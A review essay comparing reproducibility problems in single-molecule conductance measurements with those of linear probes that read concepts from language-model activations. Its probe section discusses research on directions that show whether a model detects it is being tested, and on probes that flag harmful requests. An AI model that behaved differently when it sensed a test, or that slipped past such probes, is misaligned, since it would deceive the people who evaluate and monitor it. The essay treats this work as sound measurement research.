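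If this is right, the old dispute was partly about which junctions each laboratory recorded. The low values resemble those of Haiss's group, and the medium and high values resemble those of Tao's. Li's low value for octanedithiol, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ G0, is also close to Cui's 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Li's low and high peaks for octanedithiol almost exactly cover the range of 1 to 25 × 10⁻⁵ G0 that separate laboratories had reported, so one laboratory reproduced the disagreement with a single procedure. However, the same review suggests a competing explanation for Cui's low β, which is that the dense layer of other molecules around each octanedithiol may have altered the electronic properties of the gold surface.

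The assignments to particular structures are less certain than the existence of the three series. The calculated conductances are off by a factor of about five, which is as large as the gap between the medium and high series, so only the ratio between the series supports the assignments. Li's group noticed that within a single pull the conductance stepped only from a higher series to a lower one. That fits a sulfur atom losing its bond to a second gold atom, but Leary's group saw a similar order in benzenedithiol and attributed it to an added gold–sulfur unit.

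A clear peak in a histogram needn't come from a single atomic structure. For a simulation in the same paper, the group assumed that all the contact arrangements and chain shapes it had calculated were equally likely. It still got three separate series of peaks, because many of the arrangements had similar conductances.

Agreement on β does not settle why it has that value. Li's calculation put the tunnelling barrier at 2.1 eV and two earlier ones put it at 3.5 to 5.0 eV, yet all three gave β between about 0.8 and 1.0. The spread in absolute conductances still prompted new experiments in 2022. To understand it better, Van Veen, Ornago and colleagues recorded up to 100,000 traces of alkanes with different lengths and anchors in *Benchmark Study of Alkane Molecular Chains*.

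### OPE3, where the conductance itself agrees

OPE3, or oligo(phenylene ethynylene) with three rings, is a stiff rod of benzene rings joined by carbon–carbon triple bonds. With thiol anchors on gold, it is the best-known example of a molecule whose conductance laboratories agree on. Fourteen experiments by seven independent groups all fit (2 ± 1) × 10⁻⁴ G0, according to *Advances and challenges in single-molecule electron transport*, and histograms from different techniques have a single peak in that range.

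This result rules out the simplest account of benzenedithiol, that thiols on gold can't give reproducible values. The review suggests that the OPE3 values agree because the molecule is long enough for its backbone to outweigh its anchors. That can't be the full explanation if the length law applies, because Gc multiplies the conductance at every length, so a hundredfold difference between contacts would change the conductance of long and short molecules by the same factor. Length would help only if it also made Gc vary less, for instance by keeping the electrodes away from the middle of the molecule. The full reason was unknown as of the review's 2020 version, and in particular nobody had explained why the binding site seems to matter for alkanedithiols but doesn't scatter the OPE3 values in the same way.

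OPE3's stiffness could partly explain why its conductance peaks lie in a narrow range, from 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁴ G0. In Li's calculations for alkanes, a kink changed the conductance about tenfold, while the choice between top and bridge sites changed it only fourfold. OPE3 has no flexible chain to kink. If the choice of site still changed its conductance fourfold, the spread would be only slightly wider than the threefold range of the peaks.

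Calculations for OPE3, however, suggest that the binding site can matter a great deal. Three that placed the sulfur in hollow sites on flat gold gave 0.01 to 0.023 G0, about a hundred times the measured value. Another simulated a molecule being stretched between two pointed gold tips. In the last stages, with the sulfur on top of a single atom at each end, it gave 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴ G0, very close to experiment. A further study found 4 × 10⁻⁴ G0 for top sites and only 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ G0 after moving one anchor to a hollow site, so the calculations disagree on whether hollow sites raise or lower the conductance. Perhaps laboratories agree because pulling usually brings OPE3 to the same final contact, rather than because the contact is unimportant. The published peak positions fit either explanation.

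Repeated measurements in one laboratory show that the most probable conductance of OPE3 is reproducible. In *Quantum Transport through a Single Conjugated Rigid Molecule*, Frisenda, Stefani and van der Zant compared seven gold break-junction samples that they had measured at room temperature over several years, with the same settings and the same concentration of OPE3. The conductance peaks lay between 1 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ G0. The share of pulls that caught a molecule varied much more, from 7 to 75 per cent, apparently because of differences in geometry and concentration near the gap. Each peak was also about a factor of ten wide, so the conductances of two individual OPE3 junctions can easily differ by a factor of several.

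The most probable conductance also depends on how the junction forms, so the agreed value for OPE3 applies to junctions made in the common way, by pulling. In another experiment, Frisenda and colleagues stretched the gold only until it was thin and then let it break by itself. The histogram had a sharp peak near 10⁻³ G0, several times higher than with ordinary pulling, and some of the junctions lasted for thousands of seconds. The group thinks that the outer benzene rings probably overlap with the gold in this state, which would hold the molecule more firmly and give electrons a shorter path. Ordinary pulling produced the same state, but only as a shoulder on the main peak.

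Laboratories agree on the decay constant for alkanes, but not for the OPE family. Two groups that measured OPE molecules of different lengths found β = 1.5 and β = 2.35 per unit, so each extra unit cuts the conductance by a factor of 4.5 or 10. Most such studies of ring-based wires cover only three lengths, too few to show that conductance falls exponentially with length. Laboratories therefore agree better on the conductance of OPE3 than on the decay constant of its family, which is the opposite of the pattern for alkanes.

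### Amine or thiol anchors

If variable contacts cause the spread, a better-defined anchor should reduce it. Venkataraman and colleagues tested this on benzene rings with different end groups. Using a scanning tunnelling microscope in solution, they recorded more than 3,000 consecutive traces for each molecule and discarded none. Benzenedithiol gave a broad spread of conductances, while benzenediamine, the same ring with amines in place of thiols, gave a clear peak at 0.0064 G0. The benzenediamine histogram differed from that of bare gold only between 0.003 and 0.015 G0. *Amine-Gold Linked Single-Molecule Junctions* (Quek, Venkataraman and Choi, 2007) reports the same peak from 59,000 traces, with a width of ±40 per cent.

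The proposed reason is that amines have essentially one way to bind to gold. The nitrogen atom shares its lone pair, two electrons not used in its other bonds, with a gold atom that has few gold neighbours, such as one protruding from the surface. Thiols can bind in several ways and can also drag gold atoms out of place. The amine bond can also bend without much effect on the current. Over a range of angles, the calculated coupling stayed between half and twice its usual value.

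Venkataraman's group tested the lone-pair explanation by attaching methyl groups, which obstruct the lone pair, to the nitrogen atoms of a three-carbon chain with amine ends. The unmodified chain gave a clear peak. With one methyl group on each nitrogen, only a small bump remained near the original position, and with two there was no clear peak. As with the reagent that broke disulfide bonds in benzenedithiol, removing the supposed cause removed the effect. Hybertsen, Venkataraman and Klare (2008), in *Amine-Linked Single Molecule Circuits*, later found that the same picture of the bond accounts for the trends across 41 measurements of amine-ended molecules. These three papers share authors, but several other groups have reproduced the benzenediamine peak to within a factor of two, in various solvents and atmospheres.

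Amines lost this advantage in vacuum, where Martin and colleagues found a pronounced peak for hexanedithiol at 7 × 10⁻⁴ G0 and a smaller, broader one for hexanediamine at 4 × 10⁻⁴ G0. The hexanediamine peak was not far from earlier values of 1.2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴ G0, so it changed mainly in width and height. Thiols gave the sharper peak only for these six-carbon chains. Benzenediamine had no clear peak, and benzenedithiol had only small ones.

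Martin's group explained the reversal by how long the bonds last. An amine holds gold more weakly than a thiol does, so its junctions break sooner. In solution, a broken bond can form again, which prolongs the plateau. In vacuum, with few molecules on the surface, it usually can't, and the background from slow pulling can then hide the short plateau. The explanation is plausible, but the two set-ups differed in solvent, pulling speed and supply of molecules, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

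The anchor may also matter less than this comparison suggests. Another group compared thiols, amines and carboxylic acids on alkane chains and found no major difference, only small shifts in the peaks. *Electrical properties and mechanical stability of anchoring groups for single-molecule electronics* cites earlier studies in which thiols, amines, methyl sulfides and pyridines all formed stable, reproducible junctions. A laboratory that adopts amines because they worked elsewhere needs to check that they work in its own conditions.

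### Ratios, and when they fail

The alkane result is one case of a more general pattern, in which comparisons between similar molecules reproduce better than absolute conductances. Another comes from molecules made of two linked benzene rings, with side groups that fix the angle θ between the rings. Measured conductance falls in proportion to cos²θ as the rings turn out of line, and calculations give the same dependence. Yet in one such comparison, the calculated conductances were about a thousand times too high. Theory also tends to do better at predicting how conductance changes when the electrodes connect to different atoms of the same molecule, because many of the quantities that are hard to calculate cancel in the ratio. (A later section asks whether sparse autoencoders have a counterpart, in the subspaces that their features span.)

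Contacts cancel only if they are alike for both molecules, and *Junction-Formation Route and Bias Regulated Odd–Even Effect in Charge Transport* (Xiang, 2026) reports a case in which they may not be. In some alkanedithiol measurements, conductance alternates according to whether the number of units is odd or even, instead of falling smoothly with length. This odd–even effect was pronounced when the molecules had already assembled into a layer on the gold and the measurement took place in air. It almost disappeared when the junctions formed directly in solution, and a higher voltage weakened it. Calculations suggest that the formation route and the voltage may change the effect partly through the contact geometry, which depends on the molecules' terminal hydrogen.

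An odd–even effect would distort a comparison of six units with seven, but would barely change a comparison of six with eight, since both are even. Li's 2008 values may show it slightly. In the medium series, the conductance falls by factors of 3.2 and 4.4 from an odd length to the next even one, but only by 2.2 from eight units to nine. Three steps are too few to tell this pattern from chance. Still, two laboratories that formed their junctions differently could disagree even about the ratio between neighbouring lengths.

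## From single measurements to devices: is reproducibility the bottleneck?

Researchers have worked on molecular electronics for decades without producing a commercial molecular chip, and many blame the contacts. El Abbassi, Sangtarash and colleagues (2019), in *Robust graphene-based molecular devices*, name stable devices with reproducible electronic behaviour at room temperature as one of the main challenges in scaling up. *Sequential electron transport and vibrational excitations in an organic molecule* (2016) attributes the slow progress to gold, whose atoms move so easily that the bond to the molecule is unstable. Both groups were proposing a new kind of contact, which may have led them to stress this obstacle over others. The contacts probably did hold back single-molecule circuits, but reproducible contacts alone would not have been enough to produce a commercial chip.

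### Why a circuit needs more than a measurement

Frisenda's OPE3 samples gave much the same conductance peak for years, although individual junctions varied widely. Such scatter is tolerable in a measurement because the average becomes more precise as more junctions are measured. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the conductance has a standard deviation of 1, which is a factor of ten in conductance. After 3,000 independent junctions, the uncertainty of the average logarithm is 1/√3000, or about 0.018, which is about 4 per cent in conductance.

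A circuit can't use that average, because its current flows through individual devices. With the same scatter and a bell-shaped distribution, only about 24 per cent of junctions would lie within a factor of two of the middle value. If a share p of devices is acceptable and a circuit needs all n of its devices, the chance that the circuit works is pⁿ, assuming independent faults and no spares. For p = 0.24, a circuit of five devices would work less than once in a thousand attempts. For p = 0.96, a circuit of 100 devices would work less than 2 per cent of the time. Designers can add spares or choose circuits that tolerate variation, but these measures have limits.

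### Yield and agreement

Yield is the share of devices that pass some test. Reproducibility is how closely results agree, whether between devices or between laboratories. The two can vary independently. Frisenda's samples differed greatly in how often a pull caught a molecule, but their conductance peaks were nearly the same.

A high yield can also mean little if the test is lenient. Vilan, Aswal and Cahen (2016), in *Large-area, ensemble molecular electronics*, credit Mann and Kuhn with the first successful experiment on molecular layers, in 1971, in which about 80 per cent of devices worked reproducibly. Mann and Kuhn counted a junction as working if its resistance was above 5 kilohms. This test rules out short circuits, but junctions with very different conductances could pass it.

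The yield also depends on which devices are counted. *Efficient Fabrication of Stable Graphene-Molecule-Graphene Single-Molecule Junctions at Room Temperature* reports a yield above 97 per cent, but this is for cutting gaps in graphene, before any molecules are added. El Abbassi's group made 46 such gaps and measured 23 of them after adding molecules. Nine gave a signal, which is 39 per cent of the gaps measured and 20 per cent of those made. The group had also excluded any empty gap that had a resistance below 1 gigaohm or responded to a third, controlling electrode. It had good reason to, because bare graphene gaps can produce signals that look like those of molecules.

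### Graphene in place of gold

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with bonds strong enough to keep its atoms in place at room temperature. It also lets experimenters make a fixed gap and then attach a molecule permanently. Break junctions, by contrast, keep the molecule and the metal under strain most of the time, and they need binding weak enough for molecules to move into the gap.

One way is to bond the molecule chemically to both edges of the gap. El Abbassi's group objected that the current through a strongly bonded molecule should depend heavily on the shape and chemistry of the graphene edge, which fabrication usually leaves ill-defined. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomically precise construction of uniform single-molecule junctions for molecular electronics*, tried to remove this problem by making the edges regular. They cut round holes in three-layer graphene and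 exposed it to a hydrogen plasma, which removes carbon along the crystal lattice directions. The holes grew into hexagons until the corners of two neighbouring hexagons met, leaving a pair of pointed electrodes. Once the current fell to zero, they set the width of the gap by timing further etching, at about 1.9 nanometres a minute. Finally, they attached carboxyl groups to the edges and let them react with the amine groups at the ends of the molecule.

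Of 73 devices, 60 gave a valid signal, a yield of 82 per cent. Their conductance was (1.16 ± 0.12) × 10⁻⁵ G0, and the body of the paper gives the relative standard deviation as 10.73 per cent. The abstract instead gives a "conductance variance" of about 1.56 per cent, which makes the devices look more alike than they are. That figure seems to be the square of the standard deviation in units of 10⁻⁵ G0 (0.125² ≈ 0.0156), so it would change with the choice of units.

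A spread of 11 per cent is still very small for single molecules. If the values follow a bell curve, about 94 per cent of the working devices lie within a fifth of the average. That would be excellent for a measurement, but a circuit that needed 100 such devices within those limits would succeed only about once in 600 attempts, even with the dead devices already removed.

The group also checked that the current depended on the molecule. The molecule contained azulene, a pair of fused carbon rings that can take up hydrogen ions. Acid lowered the conductance, and a base restored it. The same treatment had practically no effect on devices with a related molecule that contained naphthalene instead.

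In *Metal‐Enhanced Charge Transport and its Mechanism in Atomically Precise Ruthenium Single‐Molecule Devices*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the same etching method for three molecular wires containing ruthenium. Yields were 70 to 76 per cent, and the relative spreads were 0.91 to 1.27 per cent. But each spread comes from only five devices, so even if those five were typical, a measured spread of 1 per cent is compatible with a true spread of nearly 3 per cent. Li and Yin's figure, from 60 devices, is a safer guide to what the method can do.

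Guo's group compared these devices with two alternatives. Graphene electrodes cut by an older method, with less regular edges, gave spreads of 1.45 to 3.78 per cent, while gold break junctions gave about 37 per cent. The less regular edges therefore already gave most of the improvement over gold, which weakens the view that the edge is the main problem. But the gold figure is hard to interpret because it describes thousands of short-lived junctions instead of five permanent devices. It is also almost identical for all three molecules (37.18 to 37.20), which suggests that it partly reflects how the group calculated it.

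The same experiment shows how much a stable contact can change the answer. The conductances below are converted to units of 10⁻⁵ G0.

| Molecule | Length (nm) | Graphene | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ru 1 | 3.17 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ru 2 | 3.02 | 254 | 316 |
| Ru 3 | 4.25 | 233 | 126 |

The three molecules rank in the same order with graphene as with gold, and for each molecule the two values differ by less than a factor of two. But the decay constant between Ru 2 and Ru 3 differs elevenfold, at 0.069 per nanometre with graphene and 0.76 with gold, although this is the quantity that laboratories agree on best for alkanes. Each decay constant is calculated from only two molecules, and on graphene their conductances differ by only 8 per cent. If the true spread between devices were closer to Li and Yin's 11 per cent, five devices of each kind could barely establish that 8 per cent difference.

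These two graphene studies also share authors, so they show agreement between devices but not yet between independent laboratories. (Interpretability researchers can try something similar by training networks in ways that make repeat runs come out more alike, which a later section covers.)

### Separating the anchor from the current path

El Abbassi's group instead used separate parts of the molecule for anchoring and for carrying current. A silane group at one end bonds to the silicon dioxide under the graphene. An alkane chain, which conducts poorly, connects this anchor to a flat head group made of carbon rings. The head groups of neighbouring molecules stack together across the gap and carry the current, so the anchor can be strong without affecting the electrons much. The device therefore contains a stack of molecules rather than a single one.

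The group tested the design by changing the head. With a methyl group as the head, the current reached only about 10 picoamperes at 2 volts. A small ring system gave a current about a hundred times higher, but it fluctuated widely. A larger ring system, which overlaps more with its neighbours, gave a still higher current and 100 nearly identical current–voltage curves, without any selection of the curves. Since the anchor was the same each time, the overlap between heads must account for much of the difference in stability.

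Agreement between devices was looser. Three devices measured at 20 K had curves of similar shape, with peaks at similar voltages, but their currents agreed only to within a factor of ten. Getting the same result a hundred times from one device is therefore good evidence that it is stable, but not that the next device will match it.

### Measuring the coupling

Another approach is to predict how the contact affects the current instead of trying to make every contact the same. National Taiwan University reports that a team led by Hao Peng and Chih-Hsun Lin covered gold electrodes with a single layer of bismuth or lead atoms. The bonding electrons in these metals have a simpler arrangement than those in gold, which makes the contact easier to model. The team related the molecule's tilt to the overlap between its orbitals and the metal's, and that overlap to the conductance. This let them quantify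 the hopping integral, t, a measure of how readily an electron passes between molecule and electrode. They then extended the model to bare gold and used it to predict trends in conductance.

Small changes in t can change the conductance a lot. In standard tunnelling theory, each coupling Γ is proportional to t². When the molecule's level lies far from the Fermi energy, conductance is proportional to Γ_LΓ_R, and so to t⁴ if both contacts are alike. Changing t by a factor of 1.8 at both ends therefore changes the conductance about tenfold, roughly the size of the disagreements that the Taiwanese team set out to explain.

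The university's claim that the model resolves the old variations goes somewhat too far. Knowing how tilt affects conductance doesn't keep a molecule at one tilt, and the model can't correct for a gap that contains a dimer or an extra gold atom. Xiang's odd–even results are another reason for caution, because the trend depended on how the junctions formed even though the electrodes, anchors and repeating units were the same throughout.

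### Stiff molecules and layers

Vilan's group points out that molecules vibrate, so successive electrons cross slightly different structures, and that this effect is smaller for stiffer molecules and at lower temperatures. The simplest remedy is therefore to choose a rigid molecule, and the agreement on OPE3 is consistent with this. But benzenedithiol is rigid too, so stiffness can't make up for a variable contact.

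The oldest remedy is to put many molecules side by side in a layer. A layer averages over its contacts within a single device, so 10 to 100 scans can establish its typical behaviour, while single molecules need 1,000 to 10,000. Alkanedithiols, whose single-molecule values differ widely, are a fairly robust standard in layers, according to Vilan and colleagues. Nanowerk's *Current state of fabricating molecular electronics* (2017) describes a review of high-yield devices, all of which contacted more than about 1,000 molecules at once.

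However, the average conductance over a layer is not that of a typical molecule, because currents add and the best conductors dominate the total. If single-molecule conductances scattered by one power of ten, as in the earlier example, their mean would be about 14 times their median. Defects can matter even more. In an early experiment that Vilan's group describes, Polymeropoulos and Sagiv deliberately left holes in about 5 per cent of a layer's area. The capacitance stayed much the same, but the conductance rose tenfold, so roughly 90 per cent of the current was flowing through the holes. Such defects can be too sparse for chemical analysis to detect. A factory that made the same defects every time would produce reproducible devices, but one could learn little about the molecules from the devices' current.

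### Fragile molecules, chip factories and silicon

Even with perfect contacts, molecular layers would have faced other obstacles to becoming products. Mann and Kuhn had an 80 per cent yield in 1971, yet 45 years later Vilan's group wrote in a review that the field had not developed into a technology. That delay doesn't prove the point on its own, because the same review lists reproducibility and reliability among the problems that persisted.

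Lifetime is one obstacle to building devices. In Scientific American's *Single-Molecule Switch Can Be Flipped On and Off by Light* (2016), the physicist Ioan Bâldea says that many molecular junctions last for minutes, hours or at best days. He was commenting on an exception, a molecular switch that had worked for over a year and through more than 100 cycles. Manufacturing is another obstacle, because the chemicals and processes used in chip factories can destroy a layer of molecules. A contact that works in a laboratory may therefore not survive production.

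A platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) addresses both problems. *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices* (Zewe, August 2026) reports that Farnaz Niroui's group had made more than 1,000 devices with it. Each contains a layer of molecules less than 1 nanometre thick rather than a single molecule. The group first builds the metal electrodes by standard methods, leaving a gap between them, then adds the molecules in solution. As the liquid evaporates, capillary forces pull the flexible upper electrode down onto the layer, where attraction between the surfaces holds it. This avoids depositing hot metal on the molecules or exposing them to etching.

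On average 96 per cent of the devices worked, according to MIT Chemistry, and they went through tens of thousands of electrical cycles without signs of degradation. The group also connected some of them into a memory array. This is a strong result for yield, durability and manufacture. However, the yield doesn't show how closely the working devices match one another, and because the devices use layers rather than single molecules, the result can't settle whether single-molecule contacts can now be controlled.

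Even with reproducible contacts, molecular devices would still have to compete with silicon. Nanowerk's *Computing beyond silicon may depend on circuits built molecule by molecule* (2026) notes that the most advanced chips in mass production have transistor gates shorter than 15 nanometres. At that size, electrons tunnel through barriers meant to stop them, which wastes power. The article projects that molecular devices, which make use of tunnelling, could be packed 1,000 times more densely, but silicon chips already contain billions of transistors that work together. A molecular device has to do something that silicon can't do as cheaply, and making the device reproducible would not show that it does.

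## Probes: reading a concept from a model's activations

For alkane chains, laboratories agree on the decay constant but not on the conductance itself. Similarly, a trained probe's accuracy is usually much more reproducible than its direction.

### Training a probe

The researcher first chooses a layer and a token position (a token is a word or word fragment), then runs labelled texts through the model and records the activations there. Each text gives a vector h of several thousand numbers and a label y, which is +1 if the text has the property and −1 if it doesn't. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, train a logistic regression to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones by minimising

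(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−y(θ·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

over the weights θ and the offset b. The first term is large when the score θ·h + b has the wrong sign for many of the N texts. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. The vector θ is the probe's direction. The score depends only on how far h extends along θ, so activations can move any distance at right angles to θ without affecting it.

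A simpler method, the difference of means, averages the activations of each class and takes the direction from one average to the other.

Researchers then test the probe on texts that they kept out of training. Many report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

High accuracy on these held-out texts is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that this direction carries it or that the model uses it.

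### Equally accurate probes can point in different directions

With a squared penalty, the quantity above has only one minimum. Any solver that runs to completion reaches it from any starting point, so the seed of a logistic probe hardly matters when the data are fixed. Probes that are small neural networks have no such guarantee. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) retrained one with five seeds and tested it on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on. The standard deviation of its score across seeds was 0.10 for a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three.

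A probe's training objective can have a single minimum even when the data don't single out a direction. Suppose that two coordinates of the activations both equal the label, so that every positive text gives (1, 1) and every negative one gives (−1, −1). The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each read one coordinate, are both always right, but they are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). Any weights that add up to 1 give the same scores. The squared penalty picks (½, ½) because it has the smallest squared length, ½, compared with 1 for (1, 0). This choice is a convention, since the data support the other weights equally well.

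The convention also depends on units. If the first coordinate were ten times larger, the same penalty would give it ten times as much weight as the second. Researchers usually rescale all coordinates to the same spread first, which is another convention. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights equals 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), so it doesn't determine which of them to use.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated, and there are often fewer texts than coordinates. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), each probe had 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples. The paper warned that a probe's accuracy might be robust while its direction was noisy, so it retrained each probe on 200 random resamples of its data and counted a direction as stable only if the average cosine between the retrained directions and the original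 exceeded 0.8.

### What changes the direction

The direction computed for a concept can depend heavily on the choice of training texts. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly split 15 of the topics into two halves and computed a difference-of-means direction from each. Across four models, the average cosine between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Where the cosine was lowest, a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5 per cent of messages correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. That modest accuracy indicates a weak signal, so the result doesn't show that the direction of a strong signal would be equally unstable.

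More data should help with this kind of noise. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of directions separating examples of a concept from random examples falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But a stable direction can still be the wrong one. In one layer of one of Said's models, the direction for Yoruba had a cosine of 0.94 between halves, but it was almost exactly the direction that separates long sentences from short ones.

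More data also can't correct for the effect of prompt wording. Several groups have looked for a direction that shows whether a model detects that it is being tested, by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six wordings of each kind into 36 pairs and wrapped them around identical task texts. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

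The wording also determined the conclusion. Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82 in three of the 36 pairs. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and both of their results fall within Noël's range. On a scale where 1 means that the scores rank models perfectly reliably, the usual design with one wording reached 0.018. Unlimited task texts would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. The exact figures depend on Noël's wordings, but this is the closest parallel so far to the molecular contact. More pulls of the same kind sharpen a conductance peak but don't reconcile laboratories that form different junctions. Similarly, more task texts don't reconcile results from different wordings.

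Probes trained on different layers can read different things even when all of them are nearly perfectly accurate. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements. They were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 the same probes almost always scored false statements containing "not" as truer than true ones (an AUROC near 0). In the middle layers, they worked well on statements with and without "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

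Token position also matters, but its effect varies by model. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an evaluation word placed after a model's answer, then applied them to the last token of the answer. This worked well in one model, gave near-chance results in a second and failed in a third.

The results also depend on the penalty and the type of probe. Azizian's group found that penalising the weights' absolute values instead of their squares set most weights to zero but left accuracy about the same. In all 23 comparisons in Said's data, directions from differences of means agreed better between halves than logistic weights did. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) likewise reports that probes based on mean differences transfer best from one model to another.

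No type of probe is best in every test, however. Bhandari's small neural networks beat linear probes in five of six tests on new datasets. In the sixth, a difference-of-means probe reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for the neural network, although on the original dataset the difference-of-means probe had scored 0.54 and the neural network 0.79.

### Probing a network that has learned nothing

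Even the claim that information is present needs a baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. A probe trained on these averages told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

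The likely reason is that a random network still turns different words into different numbers. A sentence with "dreadful" in it gives different activations from one with "delightful", and a probe can pick up the difference. The information really is present, because it was in the text to begin with. What the probe can't show is that training had anything to do with it. (Random weights raise a similar problem for maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier.)

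The group then compared the trained BERT with 20 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but for sentiment no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the middle layers still differed from the random copies.

The sentiment result shows that guessing is too low a baseline, but not that BERT's training added nothing about sentiment. The test gives p = (1 + k)/21, where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model. So p is 0.048 if the trained model beats all 20 copies and 0.095 if one copy does at least as well, which means one lucky copy is enough for a layer to fail at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The trained model's advantage also grew towards the later layers.

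An older check keeps the trained model and randomises the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label and used the same label every time the word appeared. They argued that a probe could learn this task only by memorising the words' labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. When predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

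*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objected that random labels don't isolate the probe's own contribution this cleanly. Its method got 74 per cent of the random labels right, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. Judged by selectivity, the method would have been the worst probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. This kind of control task requires only the word's identity, which activations usually encode.

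Later controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

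A probe's accuracy can also fall from one dataset to another when the model's representation hasn't got any worse. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score that simple inputs can achieve, and a ceiling, the score that the full input could achieve. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for a quantity needed for that task. On a new kind of data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore recovered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 78 per cent of the available range before the change and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 82 per cent after it. Garg also rechecked four influential studies of language models against floors computed from the text alone. Some of their claims held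 up, while the text largely explained others.

### Retrained models and later checkpoints

The best evidence that probe accuracy stays stable when a model is retrained comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues' *PolyPythias* (2025). They added 45 training runs to an existing five, which gave ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They then trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and topic.

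Probe scores were similar across seeds and changed in much the same way during training. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions were less alike, with agreement of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training error. So in small models, the finding that information about properties like these is present reproduces across seeds.

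*PolyPythias* reports angles of about 20° between probes late in training, but those probes come from successive checkpoints of one run, so the result doesn't show that the directions reproduce across seeds. Comparing seeds would first require matching up the networks' coordinates, because the hundredth coordinate of one network need not correspond to the hundredth of another.

Checkpoints descended from the same model share coordinates, so researchers can move a probe between them unchanged. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one trained as a chat model and the other on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by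 only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original kind of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

Some of the rotation was harmless because it was into directions along which the prompts barely vary. If rotation alone had reduced the separation between the classes, the probes would have kept 82 to 86 per cent of it in the reasoning models, but they kept 88 to 98 per cent. It is less certain what the probes detect. They beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the original prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on the independent set, where they also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

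Other work finds similar transfer, with limits. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained partway through a model's training to predict the model's performance still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. The AUROC of a second probe design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved authorship probes between base models and their finished versions. The probes transferred with little loss when they read activations within the text, but only partly when they read them at the position where the model forms its answer.

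### Do truthfulness probes transfer?

Azizian's group trained a probe to separate true from false statements on each of seven question sets, and most of the probes failed on the other sets. The cosines between the probes were mostly below 0.5, although the probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine above 0.7 and did transfer. The group concluded that each task has its own geometry of truth.

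The worked example suggests a problem with this measure, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 even when they give identical scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead weight the comparison by how the test data vary. For probes u and v and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, their measure is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

If the two coordinates in the example always agree, every entry of Σ is 1 and the weighted cosine of the two probes is 1. If the coordinates vary independently in a new dataset, the weighted cosine falls to 0. Two probes can therefore be interchangeable on one dataset and unrelated on another, even if the model is unchanged. In Ying's tests, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 per cent.

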